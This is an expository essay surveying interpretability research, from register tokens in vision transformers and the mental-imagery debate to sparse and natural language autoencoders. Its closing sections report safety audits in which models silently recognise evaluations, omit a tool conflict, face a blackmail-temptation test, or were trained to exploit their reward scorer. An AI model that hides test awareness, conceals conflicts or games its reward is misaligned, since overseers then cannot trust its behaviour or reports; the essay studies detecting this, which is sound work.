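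Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found an extreme case of this in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. In the largest model, about 2% of the patch tokens had norms (vector lengths) roughly ten times those of the others. These tokens were mostly in plain background and appeared as bright specks on attention maps.

Linear probes could identify the position of 42% of ordinary tokens but only 23% of high-norm ones. But a probe on a single high-norm token could identify the model of a car 85% of the time, compared with 11% for an ordinary token. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, at 69% and 66%. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. They trained new models with a few extra tokens, called registers, to hold this information instead. The high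 norms disappeared from the patches, and the attention maps became much cleaner.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) traced the high norms in OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to fewer than ten MLP units. Editing these units' activations could move the high-norm tokens anywhere in the image, even into the shape of a heart, or to a blank token outside it. Moving them to a blank token in DINOv2 left its ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 86.3%. The location of such a hot spot is therefore very weak evidence that the pixels beneath it matter. The tokens do matter, since setting the units to zero lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%.

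### What registers leave unsolved

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirms the main finding for the largest DINOv2 model but shows that it does not hold for every vision transformer. The paper also reports high-norm tokens in some small models, although Darcet and colleagues had found them only in large versions of DINOv2. In Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, the high-norm tokens formed meaningful groups, and probes reconstructed their patches slightly better than those of ordinary tokens.

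In PVT, which shrinks its grid from stage to stage, a probe identified the position of high-norm tokens with 100% accuracy. The researchers counted the top 2% of tokens as high-norm, which is about one token per image on PVT's final 7 by 7 grid. If that token is always in the same place, the probe only has to learn one answer, so its accuracy may be less remarkable than it sounds.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also distinguish high attention from a high norm. In DINOv2-L, the second-largest model, they found bright specks on the attention map but no matching high norms in the output.

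Registers can remove the high norms without making the patches local again. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) measured how often the patch token most similar to the class token lay inside the box around the object. For a vision transformer, it did in 42.7% of images without registers and 41.5% with them. For a ResNet, the figure was 68.4%, with an average over the grid in place of the class token.

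They then hid patches in the input image and ran the network again. Hiding the half of the patches most similar to the class token did not hurt accuracy, and in one model hiding high-scoring patches raised it by 1.2 points. Hiding the least similar patches sharply reduced accuracy. A heatmap of similarity to the class token was therefore almost the reverse of a map of the pixels the network needed.

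Shi and colleagues blame a shortcut that the network learns because its training labels describe whole images and its attention can spread information anywhere. Supporting this, restricting attention to small windows in every layer raised the share of images whose top patch was inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but it also lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

### How information about the whole image gets into the background

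Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced the problem through the layers of DINOv2-L. In 100 photographs, they picked out the background patches that received more attention from the class token in the last layer than any patch of the object did. These patches began to attend heavily to the class token in layers 13 to 15, where it received 40% of their attention at the peak. Their norms rose sharply from around layer 17. The class token's attention concentrated on them only around layers 18 to 20.

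This order suggests that reading from the class token causes the later changes, but does not prove it. Ma and colleagues therefore limited how much attention any patch could give the class token, in every layer, and redistributed the rest among the patches. They kept the original groups of patches throughout:

| Limit on attention to the class token | Norm of affected patches | Norm of ordinary background | Class token's attention to affected patches |
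|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 0.115 |

Completely blocking the attention reduced the norms of the affected patches by 76%. The high norms don't seem to have moved elsewhere, because the average norms of the object and the ordinary background fell slightly too. This is strong evidence that reading from the class token is a major cause. It probably isn't the only cause, because the affected patches still had norms about two and a half times as high as the ordinary background. Ma and colleagues also didn't train a model from scratch with this attention blocked.

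The last layer of DINOv2-L sharply reduces the norms, so Ma and colleagues measured them one layer earlier. This reduction may explain why Baxevanakis and colleagues found no matching high norms in the model. A map drawn from the final output can look clean even if a map of the layer before it does not.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, propose instead that high-norm tokens mainly store texture and background. They trained sparse autoencoders on tokens from layer 8 of DINOv2-Small. Removing the five most active features from its high-norm tokens changed the model's final patch representations by only 0.31%, while removing the top five from the registers of a matching model changed that model's patch representations by 48%.

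However, Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real high-norm outliers in DINOv2-Small. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms, but every model has a top 2.37%, so their results may describe ordinary background patches. Removing the five least active features from the registers also changed the representations by 47%, which suggests that the damage had little to do with what the features meant.

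### Testing a heatmap

If a convolutional network ends with averaging and one fully connected layer, a heatmap fairly represents which cells contributed to a class score. Without the averaging, it still does if the method multiplies each activation by its own gradient. In either case, one can check a HiResCAM heatmap by adding up its values before rescaling them or removing negative ones. The total should equal the class score minus the bias term. Plotting the cells as plain squares avoids suggesting more detail than the grid contains.

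Claims about pixels need to be tested on the photograph itself, for example by covering the hottest area and comparing the fall in the class score with the fall from covering other areas of the same size. Zhang and Günther warn that black squares add sharp edges, which may resemble features of a class, while blurring may leave information that the network can still use. A result is more convincing if it holds for several kinds of cover.

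Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested transformer attention maps by letting the class token attend only to patches in the last layer and comparing the result with the normal output of that attention step. In the two smaller DINOv2 models with registers, the pattern of similarities between images was almost the same for both outputs, so the attention map is a reasonable guide to which patch tokens the last layer uses in those models. In the two larger models, the patterns no longer matched because the class token took much of its information from the registers. For one photograph with a very clean attention map, the cosine similarity between the two outputs was −0.009, so the patches on the map accounted for almost none of the direction of the full output.

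Lappe and Giese found a similar problem in large models without registers. The last layer adds its attention output to the information the class token already carries from earlier layers, so the final attention map can leave out most of what determines the answer.

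## Picture-like activity in the brain and what it leaves unsettled

The heatmaps laid over photographs take their layout from a grid that engineers built into the network. The visual cortex has its own layout, and activity there can look so much like the scene being viewed that many researchers have taken it for an inner picture. Psychologists were debating whether the brain uses this activity as a picture long before researchers made heatmaps for image classifiers.

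### The map in the visual cortex

The nerve fibres that carry signals from the retina to the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the brain, largely keep their order, so neighbouring points on the retina activate neighbouring points in V1. This arrangement is called retinotopy. Some of the earliest accurate maps of it came from studies of soldiers with head wounds. Tatsuji Inouye, after the Russo-Japanese War, and Gordon Holmes, during the First World War, matched the position of each soldier's wound with the part of the visual field he could no longer see.

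The map is heavily distorted. Each half of the brain covers the opposite half of the visual field, and the centre of gaze takes up far more tissue than the edges. In the next visual area, V2, the map splits along the horizontal midline. The cells for points just above the middle of the scene can therefore lie far from the cells for points just below it, although people see no gap there.

*Mental imagery* (Pylyshyn, 2002) describes a striking demonstration of retinotopy. Researchers trained macaques to stare at the centre of a pattern of flashing lights and injected the animals with radioactive sugar, which active cells absorb. They then killed the macaques and developed a record of the absorption in V1. The record showed a recognizable copy of the pattern.

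To see this copy, the researchers had to look at the whole surface at once from outside, which no neuron can do. A neuron in a later area receives signals through its connections, and these signals don't indicate where in the tissue the sending cells lie. If a surgeon could shuffle the cells of V1 while preserving every connection and its timing, the copy would become unrecognizable, but every later cell would receive the same signals as before.

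The tissue is ordered partly because chemical gradients guide growing fibres into a rough map, and partly because cells that exchange signals need less wiring if they lie close together. Cells in V1 compare nearby points of the scene, for example to detect edges, so the computation depends on which points are neighbours. This dependence works through the cells' connections rather than their positions, just as a convolutional filter covers adjacent cells of its grid no matter where the computer stores their values. The visible picture is a good guide to which cells are likely to be connected, but much weaker evidence that any part of the brain uses the layout as a picture.

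### The imagery debate

The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that people use such layouts even with their eyes closed. He held that a mental image is depictive, meaning that each part of it stands for a part of the object and distances between its parts correspond to distances on the object. A drawing of a ball on a box is depictive, while the sentence "the ball is on the box" is not. Zenon Pylyshyn replied that nobody had given adequate reasons to think that imagining uses a different format from other reasoning, which might consist of structures of symbols.

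Kosslyn's case began with response times. People who have memorized a map take longer to shift their attention between two imagined places when the places are farther apart. They also take longer to report details of an object they imagine as small. An inner display would explain both results, since longer distances take more time to cross and fine details are harder to see in a small picture.

Brain scans then seemed to show where the display was. Several studies found activity in V1 during imagery, although most of the studies Pylyshyn cites found it only in later visual areas. In 1995, Kosslyn and colleagues reported that small imagined objects produced more activity towards the back of the visual cortex and large ones more towards the front, as small and large images on the retina do. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, Kosslyn's group also stimulated the brain and found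 that early visual cortex plays a causal part in imagery. Together, these two findings are the best evidence for the depictive account, because the activity changes with a spatial property of the image and interfering with the region affects the ability to imagine.

Pylyshyn explains the response times by proposing that people who are asked to imagine something simulate what they would expect to see. To show how this could mislead a researcher, he describes a box that emits short and long pulses in a regular pattern. The pulses are Morse code for English words, so the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c" rather than from the box's wiring. Similarly, people know that it takes longer to look across a longer distance, and their scanning times may reflect this knowledge. If so, the times should change with what people believe about the task, and Pylyshyn reports that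 they do.

Pylyshyn accepts that this explanation has limits. People take longer to judge whether two drawings show the same object when the angle between the drawings is greater, and knowledge of how objects turn probably doesn't explain this. In *Mental imagery doesn't work like that*, Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2003) also argue that such tacit knowledge is not a complete explanation.

Kosslyn had at times described the space of an image as only functional, like an array in a computer whose cells can be stored anywhere in memory. Pylyshyn replies that an array doesn't force a program to visit cell 2 on its way from cell 1 to cell 3. A programmer has to add that rule, and could equally well add it to a list of sentences. But on a real surface, anything that moves continuously from one place to another must pass through the places between. The response times therefore support a depictive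 format only if the display is literally spatial, which is why the evidence from V1 became so important.

Pylyshyn objects that the 1995 scans showed larger images activating a different place, not a larger area. As a test of whether imagery uses the visual map, this asks too much. Away from the centre of gaze, position on the cortex grows roughly with the logarithm of the distance from the centre. Suppose a person imagines a ring that lies between 4 and 5 degrees from the centre, then doubles its size so that it lies between 8 and 10 degrees. The ring's width on the cortex is proportional to

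ln 5 − ln 4 = ln 10 − ln 8 = 0.22

in both cases. The ring moves without getting wider, as it would if the person were looking at a real one. The result from 1995 is therefore roughly what one should expect if imagery uses the map in the way that vision does.

But the same calculation weakens the explanation the map was supposed to provide, that people report details faster from large images because those details cover more cortex. Doubling the ring would give its details little more cortex, except near the centre of gaze, where the logarithm is a poor approximation.

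Mental images also lack some typical effects of vision. In an experiment by Peter Slezak, people memorized simple shapes and imagined them turned by 90 degrees. None recognized what the turned shape looked like from the mental image, but they did when they drew the shape from memory and turned the paper. People also can't move their eyes smoothly to follow an imagined moving object, as they can with a real one. Some people whose visual cortex is too damaged for them to see can still form mental images.

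Kosslyn answered each of these points. He argued that images are hard to reinterpret because they fade quickly and come already organized, and that signals from higher areas need not affect processes that the eyes normally drive. Kosslyn (2005) acknowledges that some patients have disrupted perception but relatively intact imagery, and explains this by saying that imagery draws on stored information. These answers are reasonable individually, but Pylyshyn objects that a theory that adds an assumption after every failed prediction explains less and less. The cases of blindness are potentially the most serious problem for Kosslyn, because a display in V1 could not survive the destruction of V1, but Pylyshyn concedes that many of these patients may have lost only part of their visual system.

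The scans support a connection between imagery and the visual map, since tacit knowledge alone gives no reason to expect activity in V1 to shift with the size of an imagined object. But they don't show the format of the representation. Pylyshyn points out that whether activity has a spatial layout, whether it involves the visual system, and whether it is depictive are logically independent questions. Stimulating V1 doesn't settle the last question, since disrupting a region would interfere with information in any format. A more informative experiment would disturb one small patch of the map and test whether people lose only the corresponding part of the imagined scene.

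### Decodable content without a visible image

People with aphantasia cannot voluntarily form visual images. In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scanned people with and without aphantasia while they tried to imagine visual patterns. A decoder, which is a probe fitted to brain scans, could identify from V1 activity which pattern the people with aphantasia were trying to imagine. One would not expect this result if activity in V1 were enough to produce an experienced picture.

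*Mind blindness decoded* (2025), from UNSW, one of the universities involved, described the result as evidence of unconscious images. Scholz, Monzel and Liu disagree in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, because the activity lacked the resemblance to perception that usually accompanies imagery. A decoder trained on brain activity from people looking at patterns could not tell the patterns apart when people with aphantasia tried to imagine them.

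Both findings can hold at once. Suppose a scan measures three places in V1. Seeing a horizontal pattern activates the first, and seeing a vertical one activates the second. Trying to imagine the horizontal pattern activates the third, and trying to imagine the vertical one activates none of them. A decoder trained on the attempts to imagine will be right every time by using the third place. A decoder trained on seeing will use the first two, so it will do no better than chance when tested on those attempts. The pattern someone is trying to imagine can therefore be decoded even though the activity doesn't resemble that of someone looking at it.

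Scholz and colleagues therefore seem right that decoding alone doesn't establish an unconscious image. Successful decoding could reflect a verbal label, a shift of attention or a visual code in a changed form. According to the systematic review, Chang and colleagues interpret their results to mean that V1 holds an imagery-related representation that contains less sensory information or contains it in a transformed form.

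In a related experiment, people remembered images for a short time. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* reports that researchers could reconstruct the remembered images from activity in early visual cortex equally accurately in people with strong and weak imagery. The decoded information also closely matched how precisely people remembered. This correlation is some evidence that the activity contributes to memory, but it can't establish that. The findings also suggest that the task doesn't require a vivid inner picture.

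None of this decides between Kosslyn and Pylyshyn. A depictive representation could exist without anyone experiencing it, and Pylyshyn always denied that the experience of an image reveals its format. Researchers also still dispute the role of V1. The systematic review cites work that links stronger but less precise imagery to a smaller V1, and an argument that the left fusiform gyrus, further along the visual pathway, matters more.

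### Whether a cortical map is a map for the brain

The philosopher Marco Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that neuroscientists have not yet observed any structural representations in the brain, even in areas with an obvious layout. He argues that cortical maps fail Gładziejewski's conditions because their layout doesn't guide action and their parts don't match parts of the world one to one.

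Facchin supports the point about action with a version of the shuffled cortex and with an experiment on rats. Researchers fitted rats with infrared sensors that sent signals to the somatosensory cortex, which contains a map of the body. In some rats, each sensor was connected to the matching part of the map, so the front sensor drove the area for the front of the head. In others, the wiring departed from the map to varying degrees. The rats with orderly wiring learned faster to respond to infrared light, but the others eventually did just as well. Facchin also cites evidence that, as young animals develop, their motor cortex gains sites that control more than one limb. Their movements improve even though the cortex becomes less like a tidy map of the body.

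The argument about parts starts from the fact that most neurons respond to several things. Cells in area MT, known for its sensitivity to motion, respond to the direction of a movement but also to its speed, size, depth and position. Hippocampal place cells respond to smells and touch as well as places. A road map still works if one dot stands for both Paris and Rome, but not if every dot stands for several towns.

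A defender can reply that distance in the tissue is not the relevant relation. For place cells, the relevant relation may be which cells tend to activate which others, and changing that would change behaviour. Facchin grants this possibility but argues that the cells' mixed responses still prevent a one-to-one match.

That answer assumes the parts of a map must be single neurons, but a direction in activation space can match one property even when no single neuron does. Facchin has a separate objection to maps in activation space. The parts of a road map all exist at once, but a brain region can produce only one pattern of activity at a time, so its possible patterns never exist together as parts of one object. This is a good objection to calling the whole set of possible responses to colours a map inside the brain. It is weaker against retinotopic activity, where responses to different parts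 of a scene occur together.

The rat experiment doesn't settle the matter either. As Facchin notes, it changed which sensors drove which cells, not just where the cells were. During training, downstream connections could have adapted until the relations the rats needed were restored. So although the result is good evidence that success doesn't require the original layout, it is poor evidence that relations among the cells' activities don't contribute to it.

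### What a brain scanner can detect

Most of the recent evidence about imagery comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. Each voxel, the smallest volume in a scan, contains roughly a million neurons, and the signal peaks five or six seconds after the activity that caused it. In *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, Guest and Love ask what the brain's code must be like for such a coarse measurement to work.

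An fMRI voxel sums the activity inside it. If one stimulus produces 3 and 5 in two groups of neurons and another produces 6 and 2, the total is 8 both times. The scan can therefore distinguish stimuli only if their differences survive this summing, for instance because neurons with similar responses lie close together. fMRI also sums activity over time, so if a neuron signalled something by firing in bursts instead of evenly, with the same number of spikes overall, the scan would not detect it.

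Guest and Love's more important condition is functional smoothness, which means that similar stimuli produce similar activity:

sim(x₁, x₂) ∝ sim(y₁, y₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are two stimuli and y₁ and y₂ are the patterns of activity they produce. Some perfectly good codes fail this condition. Suppose a stimulus has three properties, A, B and C, each equal to 1 or −1, and eight voxels hold

(1, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC, ABC)

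Multiplying two such patterns voxel by voxel and adding up the results gives

(1 + AA′)(1 + BB′)(1 + CC′)

where the primes mark the second stimulus. Each bracket is 2 if the stimuli share that property and 0 if they don't. Two stimuli that differ in a single property therefore have a similarity of 0, the same as two that differ in all three. Comparing similarities would reveal nothing about how the stimuli are related, even though the second voxel simply contains A. A ridge regression with no constant term, trained on seven of the eight patterns, would also give the eighth a score of exactly 0.

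The fact that fMRI can recover similarities, such as that between a robin and a sparrow, implies that at least part of the brain's code preserves them. It doesn't imply that the code looks like a picture. When Guest and Love multiplied inputs by random weights, the results looked like noise but preserved the similarities between the inputs well. As they added more random layers, the correlation between input similarities and activation similarities fell from 0.86 after one layer to 0.22 after eight.

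A comparable decline occurred in Inception-v3, a network trained to classify images. Photographs from related categories produced similar activations in a middle layer, but in a later layer the activations for mopeds were no more similar to those for sports cars than to those for robins. If later visual areas of the brain work in the same way, similarity analyses will find less structure there, regardless of how much information those areas contain.

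Guest and Love's inference is sound, but it shows only that a smooth component exists. They accept that the brain may also use precise timing that fMRI cannot detect. Successful scans also come from the regions and stimuli where the method worked, so they don't indicate how much of the code is smooth.

### Pictures reconstructed from scans

Some of the most convincing evidence for pictures in the brain seems to come from software that turns a scan into an image of what a person saw. Many recent systems work in two steps, which *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, writes as

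Î = G(h(x))

Here x is the scan, G is an image generator, and h is a decoder that converts the scan into the features G uses. The generator has learned from a huge number of images what photographs usually look like. If the decoder recovers only that the person was looking at an aeroplane, the generator can still supply the wings, the windows and a blue sky. As the scan contributes less, the output gets closer to the generator's typical picture for the category but looks just as realistic.

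*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) tested methods that rely on text descriptions of images to reconstruct what people saw from their brain activity. The methods gave good results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans of people looking at photographs. On another dataset, Deeprecon, their output looked realistic but matched what people had seen much less well. Even when people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures that were very different from the shapes.

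Common scores can be high even when a system recovers nothing about the particular image a person saw beyond its category. In one test, a computer checks whether a reconstruction is closer to that image than to another image. Suppose a system recovers only which of ten equally common categories the image belongs to. The other image comes from a different category 90% of the time, and the system is then right. In the remaining 10% of cases, it has to guess and is right half the time. Its score is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%.

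Choosing among outputs is another source of error. *Seeing Without Seeing* reports that researchers have obtained convincing reconstructions from randomized brain data by generating many images and keeping the best. The information about the target then comes from the person or program that chooses. Running the whole system on scrambled scans, with the same rules for choosing, shows how good a picture it can produce without information from the brain.

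The generator can also cause a reconstruction to fail. Researchers test it by replacing the decoder's output with the true features of an image and checking whether it reproduces that image. Text-guided systems produce something with a similar meaning but a different appearance, so even a perfect decoder could not make them reproduce what the person saw. An older approach, which adjusts an image until its features match the decoded ones, passes this test. But a faithful reconstruction would still show only that the scan contains the information. The generator determines the image's format, and a system could produce the same picture from a code with no spatial layout.

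### Mapping a microprocessor

These methods are hard to judge on the brain because nobody knows the right answer. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tried them on a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors used in early home computers and game consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

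"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment on a simulated chip that ran three video games. The researchers removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Some removals stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. A transistor like this performs a small step in some general operation that the other two games happened not to need in the same way, but by the logic of many studies of brain damage, it would count as a "Donkey Kong transistor".

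They also drew tuning maps by comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to particular brightness levels. The tuning was real, but as with the place-like units in image classifiers, the obvious interpretation was wrong, because none of these transistors serves to represent brightness.

Averaging activity over areas of the chip, much as a brain scanner averages over tissue, gave signals that differed from area to area without revealing what each area computes. Looking for the main patterns across all the transistors worked somewhat better, since some of the patterns followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording could recognize these only because they already knew the chip has such signals. None of the analyses recovered the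 account an engineer would give, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form parts such as adders and registers, and those parts carry out a program's instructions.

A chip is an imperfect model of a brain. It has far fewer parts, often fails if it loses one, and keeps its program in a separate memory. Three commercial games are also a poor set of experiments. A researcher who could write short programs, such as one that adds two numbers and one that only copies them, would have a much better chance of finding the circuit that does addition.

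## Readings made without labels: sparse features and descriptions in words

A probe can find only the properties that a researcher thought to label, and nobody has a parts list for a language model as engineers have for a microprocessor. This is a serious limitation when a researcher wants to explain a model's strange behavior. For example, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. The useful clue turned out to be the property "the user's first language is really Russian", and a researcher could train dozens of probes without thinking of that one.

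Some methods therefore start from the activations instead of a chosen concept. They convert each activation vector x into something a person can read, then rebuild the vector from that readable form alone. Since there are no labels to check against, the accuracy of the rebuilt vector x̂ takes the place of a right answer:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation vector. This is R² for whole vectors. A high value means that the readable form contains enough information to rebuild most of the vector. It doesn't mean that someone who reads it will learn something true about the network.

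### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or feature, has a direction in activation space. An encoder calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the directions in those proportions:

z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here z lists the features' activities, f sets negative values to zero, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimizes the average of

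‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The second term penalizes activity, so most features are zero for any one input. Some newer versions limit the number of active features directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the k most active. The dictionary is usually many times larger than the layer, in line with the superposition hypothesis.

This loss doesn't measure what a feature means or how the network uses it. Suppose a network represents "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so that a red square produces (1, 1). An SAE with these two directions rebuilds the vector exactly, with a total activity of 2. An SAE that also has the direction (0.71, 0.71) can rebuild it just as well with an activity of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a feature for red squares, although the network has no such feature.

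Features also come without names, so a language model usually describes each one from the inputs that activate it most strongly, as with single units. Researchers then score the description by how well another model can use it. In simulation scoring, the second model predicts the feature's activity on new text. In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the feature, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Other common scores measure explained variance, how well a few features can identify a concept (sparse probing), and whether editing some features changes the model's output in a precise way (causal editing).

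### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first used artificial data with known features to test whether good scores mean that an SAE has found the right features. Each vector had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one vector in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

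All four types of SAE tested had an explained variance of about 71%, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. An SAE can miss this many features and still score well because common features dominate the data. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so missing the rest lowers explained variance relatively little. This is a weakness when SAEs are used to find rare but dangerous behaviour.

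When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, which limits activity across a whole batch of inputs, found 3 of the 3,200. Some SAEs can evidently find the right features under favourable conditions, but we can't tell from explained variance whether they have.

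Real activations have no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. One baseline kept every feature's direction at its random starting value and trained the rest. Another froze the encoder weights, which largely determine when a feature is active. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to the random start stayed at 0.8 or above. On activations from language models, the scores were close:

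| Measure | Fully trained SAEs | Baselines with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen baseline isn't fully random, because training can still move its directions. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that start. In the main experiment's layer of 2,304 units, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could have moved the soft-frozen directions a long way towards real features. The comparison therefore shows that the usual scores barely change when an SAE can't move freely to the best directions, not that random features are as good as learned ones.

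In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially for the larger models, descriptions of the features scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

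This control suggests that random networks do well here because traces of individual words survive in them, which is also why probes succeed on them. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they were more abstract. Scores for descriptions don't measure this difference.

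A poor average score for SAEs doesn't discredit every feature they find. The features that led researchers to the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, passed further tests. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe another case, in which a Claude model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

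The Texas feature came from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates a model's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. The transcoder could have been a poor imitation, but the researchers measured the effect on the original model, which makes the evidence much stronger. Still, the editing scores above limit what this evidence can show. If partly random dictionaries can edit a model equally well, a successful edit confirms that a direction carries certain information, but not that the SAE divides the activations the way the network does.

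### Descriptions in ordinary English

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced the dictionary with English text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector into a short description, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector.

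The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted where a word's vector would go, and writes four or five snippets about what the activation means. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. A learned affine map converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token of the description into the rebuilt vector. The two are trained together, the reconstructor by regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

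Two copies of a model could not learn this without preparation, because the verbaliser produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained both parts on these guesses, which gave an explained variance of 0.3–0.4. Training the two parts together then raised it to 0.6–0.8. This stage included a penalty to keep the verbaliser close to its original style. Without such measures, the training would not require the text to be readable.

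The researchers evaluated NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could predict what information an activation would contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on one classification task. The researchers note that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results don't show that NLAs reveal anything a reader couldn't learn from the text.

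Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed a better test of this. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text itself. The NLA had brought out information that Qwen held but could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so a more capable model could get the information without Qwen's activations.

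### NLAs in safety audits

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In conversations where the model switched to Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model used it and before any obvious cue in the prompt. The pattern was similar for four other languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. This is probably the most convincing of the cases, because the descriptions led to a discovery that the researchers could check without the NLA.

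In another case, a calculation tool was rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how features affect one another and the output, supported this explanation.

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description by editing it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the next line of the couplet with "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation, the model switched to the new rhyme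 about half the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same technique on a prompt that asked for an odd number but stated elsewhere that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. After they edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty, it gave odd numbers more often. The effect was fragile and did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model. They regard it as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld argue for a weaker interpretation, which seems right. The edited vector may have acted like a new instruction in the prompt, so the result shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that it is a belief.

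The most important use of NLAs was to look for signs that the model recognized a safety test without mentioning it. Researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the NLA description of any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the share of transcripts flagged. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised that share, and subtracting it lowered the share.

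These results show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use, but Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested. The rate is also a poor estimate of how often a model is suspicious. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail someone, NLAs flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did, partly because the 50 sampled tokens often included none from the relevant passage.

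Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that its developers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA sometimes found this motive without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. According to the website Noqta, agents with NLAs succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for the baselines.

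### Why a false description can rebuild an activation

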